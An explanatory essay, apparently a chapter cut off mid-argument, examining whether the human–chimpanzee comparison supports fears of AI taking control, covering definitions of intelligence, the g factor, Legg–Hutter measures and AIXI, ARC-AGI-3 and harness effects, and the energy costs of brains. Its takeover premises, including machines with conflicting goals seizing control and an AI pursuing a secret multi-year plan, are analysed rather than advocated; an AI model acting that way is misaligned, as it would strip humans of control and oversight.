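# What intelligence is good for, and what that implies about the risk from AI

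## The question and its terms

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity start from a comparison between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and the usual explanation is that people have better minds. If better minds gave people control over chimpanzees, machines with better minds than ours could gain control over us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it the second species argument.

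People disagree about how strong the comparison is as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, use the comparison in their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shares much of the worry but calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight".

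### The inference in steps

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not control the fate of humans.
2. Humans have this control because their minds are better.
3. The link between better minds and more control continues above the human level.
4. People can build machines whose minds are better than human minds by a wide margin.
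5. So people can build machines that could control the fate of humans.
6. Some of these machines would have goals that conflict with human goals, and would take control in order to reach them.

Few people dispute step 1, though Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits. (Cities have fought rats for centuries and still have them.)

Step 2 is harder. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. The computer scientist Davis (2014) makes a similar point about evolution in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last stretch that produced us, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Carlsmith also suspects that one person without schooling or tools would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Some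 of humanity's power may therefore come from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could reinvent it alone. How much is an empirical question that depends on what larger brains do for animals, what disadvantages they bring, and how our ancestors came to surpass the other apes.

Davis also doubts step 3 in his review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about systems far better than humans at nearly every mental task. As Davis reads him, Bostrom expects such a system to stand to a human as a human stands to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it stood to us as an elephant stands to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that the routes to superintelligence Bostrom describes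 have little in common with the differences between mammal brains, so the elephant gives no special reason to expect a small gap. That is a fair reply, but it removes an objection to step 3 without adding support for it. Support would have to come from evidence on whether more ability has brought more success to people with high scores on mental tests, forecasters, scientists waiting on experiments, and leaders and persuaders.

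For step 4, Carlsmith appeals to the physical limits of the brain. It has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second. These figures make it likely that better minds than ours are possible, but they don't show how much better, because nobody knows how the speed of the parts affects the quality of the thinking. Judging existing machines also requires some way to compare them with people and animals.

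If steps 1 to 4 all hold, step 5 follows, which is a claim about what machines could do. Step 6 needs premises about goals, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't provide any. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for existential risk in three parts: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. The species comparison is relevant only to the third part. Whether intelligent systems must pursue goals, and whether those that do will seek power, are separate questions, and some of the evidence on them comes from tests on AI models. Carlsmith, whose own argument for catastrophe has six premises, thinks the most important difference between the two cases is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution,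 whereas people can shape many aspects of how machines are developed. He leaves open whether people can do this well enough.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

Writers usually say "more intelligent" where the steps have "better minds". "Intelligent" has at least three senses in this debate, and an argument can look sound merely because its author switches between them.

Psychologists use "intelligence" for what mental tests measure in people. People who do well on one such test, such as a vocabulary test, tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor that summarises this pattern is called *g*. An IQ score is a rough estimate of *g*. These measures rank people against other people, which makes them a poor guide to machines. MIRI quotes Bostrom's example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what such an AI could do, because it might be little more than a set of special-purpose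 routines for solving test questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in a much wider sense, to mean the property that separates humans from mice. A common objection to their position holds that intelligence is overrated, because charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars get further than clever people do. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, accepts this observation but rejects the definition of intelligence behind it. Nerds and jocks both have the property that Yudkowsky and Soares mean. The page argues that charisma comes from processes in the brain, many of them unconscious, and that a soldier's aim does too. An earlier MIRI essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, makes the same point about charisma and answers similar objections about guns and money by pointing out that humans invented both.

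The reply about charisma works. If a politician's gift for reading a crowd is a mental ability, then a machine could in principle have it, and "book smarts don't run the world" is no comfort. The replies about guns and money establish less. They show that a species with human minds can produce guns and money over a very long time, but not that intelligence would be enough for a person facing a gunman this afternoon or a machine with no money of its own. The wide definition also raises the bar for calling a machine more intelligent than humans. A system that beats mathematicians at finding proofs has one part of what separates us from mice, and somebody would still have to check whether it has the others.

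In its broadest sense, intelligence is success at reaching goals across many environments. Computer scientists have proposed formal measures of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares give an informal version in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that predicts what will happen and steers events towards some outcome counts as intelligent. The stock market predicts company prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards towards checkmate. Both work in a narrow domain, while human brains predict and steer in a great many. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of the book, objects that markets already meet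 this definition, since they both predict and steer. The example does show that a system can be superhuman in this sense, at least within its domain, without resembling the strategist people picture when they hear "superintelligence".

A writer can easily slide from one sense of "intelligence" to another. The writer cites machines that pass hard examinations (test intelligence), recalls that humans rule over chimpanzees because they are more intelligent (everything that separates human brains from other brains), and concludes that the machines will achieve their goals even if we oppose them (success at goals). Each statement may be true in its own sense of the word, but the conclusion follows only if machines that do well in examinations are also intelligent in the other two senses.

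### The circularity problem

If intelligence simply means success at reaching goals, then the person who gets their way most often is by definition the most intelligent. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls offering this definition in conversation and being told that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel admits that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. On this definition, "intelligence gives power" is true but empty, because it means only that those who achieve a lot achieve a lot. In its reply to Davis, MIRI granted that the claim is trivial if "intelligence" just refers to a kind of power.

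Suppose instead that intelligence means abstract reasoning, the ability to manipulate concepts and solve unfamiliar problems on paper. The claim could then be false, so anyone who makes it needs evidence. Who governs the world's large countries suggests that, among people, abstract reasoning and political power are at best loosely related.

A definition of intelligence can be broad without being circular. In the simplest approach, Carlsmith defines "more intelligent" as better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and expressly excludes "achieving objectives". Whether those abilities help achieve objectives then remains an open question. MIRI hints at another approach when it describes intelligence as the kind of power that does not depend on physical strength or on the particulars of the surroundings. One could measure this by giving everyone the same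 starting position, as chess does. Both players have the same pieces, so a long record of wins reflects skill rather than wealth. It would still be an open question whether people or machines that win from equal positions also win in the world, where positions are very unequal.

The predictive half of intelligence needs no such arrangement, because anyone can score forecasts against what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a rule that scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. If the score were simply that probability, a forecaster who thinks rain is 80 percent likely would do best to claim certainty, which would score 0.8 on average, against 0.68 for honestly stating 80 percent. The logarithm removes this incentive, because a claim of certainty that turns out wrong receives an unlimited penalty. A system can score very well under this rule without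 influencing anything, and the argument depends on this separation between prediction and influence.

From here on, *intelligence* means the mental abilities that let a system reach goals in varied situations: predicting, planning, learning, communicating and inventing. *General intelligence* is ability that carries over to many different tasks, including new ones. By these definitions, someone can be highly intelligent and still fail to reach their goals.

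### Intelligence as "magic"

Even when "intelligence" is clearly defined, it can be misused. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum post by the pseudonymous XiXiDu, criticizes people for offering the word as an explanation when it explains nothing. The post proposes testing this by replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in the sentence "the AI will use its superior intelligence to gain vastly superhuman capabilities within weeks" and checking whether the reader has lost any information. If both versions lead us to expect the same events, the word added only a feeling of having understood.

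One reader answered that saying a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, even without any account of its muscles, since it might have won through a head start. Likewise, "General Lee won because he was intelligent" rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. Another reader replied that this is harder to establish than it sounds. A general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row may have been lucky, since pure chance would give one general in sixteen that record. If skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, and a skilled general always wins, the four victories make skill about 94 percent likely. If only one general in a hundred has such skill, the same victories make it about 14 percent likely.

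That arithmetic should worry anyone who infers intelligence from success after the fact, and human dominance is a success that only one species has had. The cheetah example still seems to support the narrower point that "intelligence" can explain something, provided the speaker says which rival explanations it excludes. XiXiDu's test remains useful for claims about AI. "It will outwit us" is much easier to examine once the speaker names the capacity involved, whether persuasion, planning or the design of new technology, and describes what that capacity has accomplished so far.

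Yudkowsky and Soares answer demands for precision differently. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they observe that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees none, so intelligence is something real even if no one can define it. Similarly, a person caught in a forest fire burns without understanding the chemistry of combustion. These examples show that something can be dangerous before anyone defines it, but they are weaker evidence of how large the danger from AI is. People feared fire before they understood its chemistry because they had seen what it does, and we have no such experience with machines far more capable than any human.

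### Intelligence, knowledge, access, agency and power

Intelligence is different from power. A prisoner who reasons better than anyone else in the building still cannot open the door, while a head of state who struggles with a briefing paper can move an army by signing it.

The prisoner has intelligence but lacks *access*, which is the set of actions a system is able and permitted to take in the world. A telephone in the cell would increase the prisoner's access but not their intelligence. *Knowledge* is separate from both and means the information a system already has or can look up. A copy of the guards' rota might help the prisoner more than another twenty points of IQ, and the head of state can draw on the knowledge of a whole civil service. *Power* is the capacity to bring about outcomes, including against the wishes of others. The head of state has a lot of power because other people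 obey whoever holds the office.

*Agency* is the degree to which a system selects actions because of their expected effect on a goal. If the prisoner gives superb legal advice to every inmate who asks but otherwise plans nothing, the prisoner has high intelligence and little agency. A much less intelligent neighbour who spends every evening digging a tunnel has more agency. The same combinations can occur in machines. A model that only answers its users' questions is much like the prisoner who gives legal advice. A developer who connects the model to a bank account changes its access without changing its intelligence.

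These quantities can also turn into one another. The prisoner might talk a guard into lending a key, which converts intelligence into access, and access into power. The more often a smarter prisoner succeeds at this, the higher the *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more a system achieves when its intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. The returns are high in a prison with lonely guards and old locks. In another prison, the only way out may be a gate that opens once a year. That gate is the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the speed of the whole process, and a prisoner who plans ten times faster still waits just as long for it to open.

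## Comparing the intelligence of people, animals and machines

For more than a century, psychologists have compared people by their scores on mental tests, and biologists and computer scientists have borrowed their methods for animals and machines. These methods are good at ranking members of one group against each other, but the argument from chimpanzees to machines requires comparing different kinds of minds, which is harder.

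### What *g* shows in people

Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people ten tests, such as defining words, doing sums, rotating shapes in the head and repeating lists of digits backwards. For each pair of tests she calculates the correlation, a number that is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no such relation. These correlations are almost always positive, as Charles Spearman noticed in 1904, which means that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis condenses the ten scores into *g*, the single underlying variable that best accounts for the correlations.

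The more strongly the tests correlate, the more *g* accounts for. In a simple version of the method, the psychologist finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variance, meaning the differences between people, as possible. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, this share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Ten unrelated tests would give 10 percent, which is no more than one test contributes by itself. Ten tests that all correlate at one third would give 40 percent. Real results are similar. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, puts the human figure at about 40 percent, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) puts it at about half.

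That leaves at least half of the variance unexplained, so two people with the same *g* can have different strengths. The factor also doesn't prove that the brain has a single general faculty. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if the mind consisted of many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large random sample of them. Any two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap. Researchers still debate what *g* is biologically, as *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* notes, even though it helps predict people's health and survival.

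Comparing different kinds of minds raises a more basic difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* is a feature of the population that took the tests and doesn't measure how general any one member's abilities are. In a city of clones with equally good minds, scores would differ only by chance, so factor analysis would find no *g*, even though every inhabitant could learn calculus, cook dinner and argue a case in court. *g* also has no zero and no unit that carries over to another population. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 percent of people, not that they have 30 percent more of anything than the average person.

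### The same factor in animals and AI models

Biologists look for *g* in animals by giving many individuals of one species several unrelated problems. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this work in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but warned that researchers still had to check, particularly in primates, whether the statistical factor reflects it. In the mouse studies that *A Modular Mind?* cites, a single factor accounted for 23 to 44 percent of the variance, much as in people. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists further reports for dogs, non-human primates and some birds.

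Similar percentages can have different causes. Animals may solve many of the tasks by associative learning (connecting a cue with a reward), while people look for a rule. Supporters of a rival view think the mind consists largely of specialised modules that evolved separately. They point out that brain damage can destroy one ability and leave others intact, which would be surprising if all of them depended on one general faculty.

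Even if every species had its own *g*, a mouse's and a monkey's would not be on the same scale. One could instead compare the average scores of whole species, and a meta-analysis of several groups of primates has found that species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. But *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of small South American monkeys called tamarins, cautions that these correlations may be spurious. A species that was dexterous, calm during testing and eager for the food rewards would do well on all the tasks, regardless of how well it reasoned.

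AI researchers study models instead of people, and use benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead of mental tests. The common factor is much stronger among models than among people. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Ruan and colleagues in which one component accounted for around 80 percent of the variance in benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4 percent among leading models. Its main component accounted for as much variance as 9.5 separate benchmarks, a figure that would rarely exceed 1.8 in random data. By the formula above, twelve benchmarks would give this result if every pair correlated at about 0.78.

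The mix of old and new models probably explains part of this. It is like giving four-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds the same tests. The older children do better at spelling, sums and the long jump, so one factor explains most of the differences, but this hardly shows that spelling and jumping depend on a common ability. Newer AI models likewise tend to benefit from more computing power, more data and better training methods all at once. But *One Capability or Many?* suggests that the factor stays just as strong among models near the frontier, and if so, the mix of models can't be the whole explanation.

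The research organisation Epoch AI uses the pattern to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how it works. The index combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Epoch uses item response theory, a method also used in school examinations, to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test takers together. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. To fix the scale, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more intelligent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

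*FrontierCS 2* (2026), which adapts Epoch's method to research tasks in computer science, makes it easier to see what a point on such a scale means. An agent (a model together with the software that lets it act) passes a task half the time if its score equals the task's difficulty, and ten points correspond to one unit of log-odds. In the simplest model of this type, an agent ten points above a task's difficulty would pass it about 73 percent of the time, and an agent twenty points above it about 88 percent. A difference in points can therefore be converted into a predicted success rate, unlike a difference in IQ. Human experts have no score on this scale, however, because a human reference solution is the standard an agent must beat to pass a task.

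A strong main factor still allows some specialisation. Epoch analysed its own benchmark data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found a second component on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. They were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected for their general level.

### A measure for every possible agent

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that doesn't depend on any population of test takers. Some tasks that people find demanding are trivial for a machine, as Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, observe. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they set out to find a definition that was formal, objective and, ideally, usable as a practical test. Their measure is

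Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards and that a computer program could simulate. A maze, a chess match and a simulated stock market all qualify. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 30.

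The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described before the measure existed. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight, again by the factor 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. It then calculates the average reward of each possible course of action over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. If a lamp has lit up after every press of a button, AIXI gives more weight to "the button lights the lamp" than to "the button lights the lamp until Thursday", because the second needs a longer program. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it pulls an unknown lever whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by pulling it.

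*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, stresses that AIXI's weighted average across environments is unbeatable, but that it doesn't win in every environment. The report adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model and not with the finished model. By the same reasoning, its human counterpart would be a newborn child and not an engineer.

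No computer can run AIXI, because no program can determine in general whether another program will eventually produce an answer or run forever. For the same reason, no one can calculate the exact score of a person, a crow or a chatbot. Programmers have written approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues consider the brute-force versions impractical because each equal step in intelligence would require rapidly growing amounts of computation. AIXI also cannot represent itself or any agent like it, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Recent extensions of the theory address this gap.

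### Who wins depends on the weights

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two. Agent B earns the full reward only in the other two. A's score is 0.5 and B's is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, so A is the more intelligent agent. If we reverse the weights, A's score is 0.125 and B's is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, so B is now the more intelligent agent even though neither has changed.

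Legg and Hutter's formula derives the weights from the length of programs, so they depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. An environment that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Theorists often treat this difference as harmless because it can't exceed the fixed length of a program that translates between the two languages. It is harmless for some purposes, but if the translation program is 100 bits long, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to 2^100.

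In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines on which one of the simplest environments is a world where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses such a machine can stick to the routine forever because trying anything else looks too dangerous, so it never discovers that the danger is imaginary. They also proved that for any computable agent, however dull, there is a reference machine on which it comes as close as you like to the maximum score. They concluded that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is entirely subjective.

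Equal weights for everything produce no ranking, even though they would seem fairer. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search problems in the 1990s, and Wolpert did the same for learning, in results known as the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose the task is to predict the next digit after 010101. Half of all possible continuations start with 0 and half with 1, so if they all count equally, following the pattern works no better than tossing a coin. The same holds for any method on any problem when we average over all the ways the unseen part could turn out.

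These theorems rule out any ranking of minds that makes no assumption about which environments matter. They don't prove that general intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes claim, because they average over all possible worlds, and we live in one where patterns tend to persist. People, crows and language models all benefit from that.

Legg and Hutter assume Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Genewein and colleagues reply in effect that the weights aren't arbitrary, because they follow from first principles in the mathematics of information. Even if they are right about simplicity in general, the choice of reference machine remains open, and they acknowledge that it may matter in practice. They also consider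 limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, though AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit. Such a limit seems sensible for judging whether a machine could take control of our world, since excelling in worlds that don't exist wouldn't help it do so.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers should stop treating skill as intelligence, because developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it or letting it practise without limit. A program that has played millions of games of chess may be unbeatable at chess but unable to play draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over a stated range of tasks, given the knowledge it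 starts with and the experience it gets. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the more intelligent player is the one who needed less practice and started with less relevant knowledge.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, builds its tests on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions of its ARC-AGI test were puzzles with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning before they can plan how to win.

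To compare machines with people, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. The comparison favors people, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

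The comparison looks different if we count resources other than actions. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game, and it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's cheapest run through the private set of games cost $17,332, or $173 per game even if the set held a hundred games. Counting actions also leaves out what the players knew before they started. People draw on their childhood and a long evolutionary history, and Astra draws on its training on an enormous amount of human writing, some of it no doubt about games. Chollet's definition requires some allowance for this prior knowledge, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

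### The model and its harness

A language model can't play a game without a *harness*, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

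The harness made more difference than the amount of thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In July, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same sensitivity to two settings, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies as retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

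This makes it easy to exaggerate progress. News reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness, still about eight times Sol's score. That was also about twice the leading score in July, Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

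A harness can supply much of the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes one harness as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". That harness scored 95.3 percent on the public games in April 2026, months before any model came close on its own. OpenClaw, a harness with memory and tools for running code, scored 5.2 percent on the same games.

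Which of Astra's two scores to use depends on what we want to know. To find out whether one model is better than another, we have to keep the harness the same, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. The Epoch index instead uses each model's best result on a benchmark under any setting, so it doesn't compare models under equal conditions. To find out what a machine could do in the world, we have to consider the model and harness together, because that is how people will use them. The adapter also seems closer to how people play, since they don't lose their train of thought between moves.

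Neither score shows that Astra is generally intelligent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize doesn't claim this, and notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life.

### Uneven abilities

People who are good at one mental task are usually at least decent at others, so we learn to infer one ability from another. We expect someone who can prove a difficult theorem to remember what we told them yesterday. With machines this inference often fails. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They separately tested ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of the human mind and gave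 each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

An average can hide a gap like this. A system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for long-term memory would be like a brilliant colleague with amnesia who needs a new briefing every morning. The gap would hardly affect a system that proves theorems, but it would seriously handicap one that had to carry out a secret plan over several years, unless its harness stored notes for it.

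Newer models are uneven as well. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) it led on only four of the nine tests in the index. Claude Opus 5.5 was better at programming, and three other companies' models were better at knowledge work. (Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.)

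Because of this unevenness, AI is unlikely to reach "human level" in every ability at once. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks already, since its strongest abilities will be far beyond the human median by the time its weaker ones reach it.

They set a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology because experts with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. AlphaFold, which predicts the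 shapes of proteins better than any person, doesn't qualify because it works in only one domain. A system that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

This is a better standard for the argument about control than comparison with an individual. Chimpanzees lost their forests to human societies with farms, tools and armies, and a machine that opposed humanity would likewise face organisations rather than one clever person. Genewein and colleagues allow that a superintelligence could also be a collective, made up of millions of copies working in parallel, which is one of several advantages digital minds have over ours.

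### Which comparisons are sound

The safest comparisons concern one task at a time, under conditions the tester states. "Astra needed about half as many actions as the median successful player" is such a comparison, and anyone can ask whether the games, the harness and the choice of players were fair. It also matters that the same people test every system. ARC Prize verifies scores itself because companies often use different problems and prompts when they test their own systems. With animals, the tester also has to make sure the task suits their bodies and senses.

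An average over a stated set of tasks can also be sound, but it measures performance only on that set, with those weights. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Argon and Astra the same score, 53. On the Vals Index, which weights its tasks by each sector's share of the American economy, Argon was almost six points ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*. Argon and Astra are a real example of agents A and B. An index's tasks can also change. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, Chinese open models lost tens of percent overnight although the models had not changed, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

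A single scale is most useful for similar systems whose abilities rise together, which is why the Epoch index can track progress among language models. A lead of a point or two means little, but a large gap usually shows up on most tests. But *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* notes that a score derived from benchmarks stops rising once models have mastered all of them.

No existing scale covers mice, chimpanzees, people and machines, so Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might be to us as we are to mice can't be a measurement. But "machines with better minds than ours" has a clear meaning without a universal scale. If agent A does at least as well as agent B in every environment that counts, and better in some, then A scores higher whatever positive weights the environments are given, and no choice of reference machine can reverse the order. Adult humans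 nearly meet this condition when compared with chimpanzees in planning, communicating and inventing, and DeepMind's superintelligence would meet it when compared with human organisations.

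## What larger brains do for animals, and what they cost

Most animals still have small brains, which suggests that better minds are not an advantage everywhere. One reason is how much energy a brain needs. The adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Gram for gram, that is roughly twelve times as much as the rest of the body uses. According to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, most of the brain's energy goes into pumping charged particles across the membranes of nerve cells, which keeps the cells ready to fire.

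### How bodies pay for brains

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet at rest the two species use about the same amount of energy per kilogram of body weight, so some other part of the human body must use less. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that it was the gut, which, like the brain, uses a lot of energy. According to their *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, our ancestors began eating richer food, such as meat and tubers, and eventually cooked it. A smaller gut could digest this diet, and the energy saved could support a larger brain.

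If mammals in general made this trade, species with large brains for their size should have small guts. Navarrete and colleagues looked for this pattern in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates, and didn't find it for the gut or for any other organ that uses a lot of energy. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* treats this as a refutation of the hypothesis. But the larger-brained mammals did carry less fat. Perhaps brains and fat both protect against hunger, since an animal that can work out where to find food in a bad season needs less fat.

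The hypothesis has more support in fish. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* that Lake Tanganyika cichlid species with larger brains have smaller guts. Other researchers have looked for trade-offs with the liver, muscles and testes, as *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* recounts. Different animals probably meet their brains' energy needs in different ways. Our ancestors may still have done it by evolving smaller guts, because the lack of a general pattern across 100 mammals doesn't rule out the trade-off in one of them.

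Animals with large brains also tend to breed slowly. Primates with larger brains start to breed later, and primates, whales and dolphins all have unusually few young for mammals. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains* describes a "grey ceiling", the brain size at which a species breeds so slowly that it risks extinction.

### When learning beats a fixed habit

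The usual explanation is that a larger brain benefits an animal by letting it adjust its behaviour, above all by learning. In a thesis on fruit flies, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery (2003) points out that an inborn habit can change only from one generation to the next, whereas an animal that learns can change its behaviour within its lifetime. Learning should therefore be useful where the right behaviour keeps changing.

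Mery also lists the disadvantages of learning. Inexperienced animals make mistakes. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are still bad at finding food. Learning itself uses energy, and an animal has to build and maintain the nerve tissue that makes learning possible, even if it never learns anything.

A small model shows how these costs and benefits balance. Suppose a bird can eat red berries or black berries, and only one kind is nourishing, but which one it is can change between generations. Some birds are born with the habit of eating red ones. If red is the right choice in a fraction *p* of generations, and we count success as 1 in those generations and 0 in the others, the habit's average success is *p*. Other birds learn which berries to eat. They lose a fraction *s* of their lives to trial and error,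 and the ability to learn costs them a further fraction *c*, so their success is about 1 − *s* − *c* in every generation. Learning wins if this is more than *p*, or in other words if

1 − *p* > *s* + *c*

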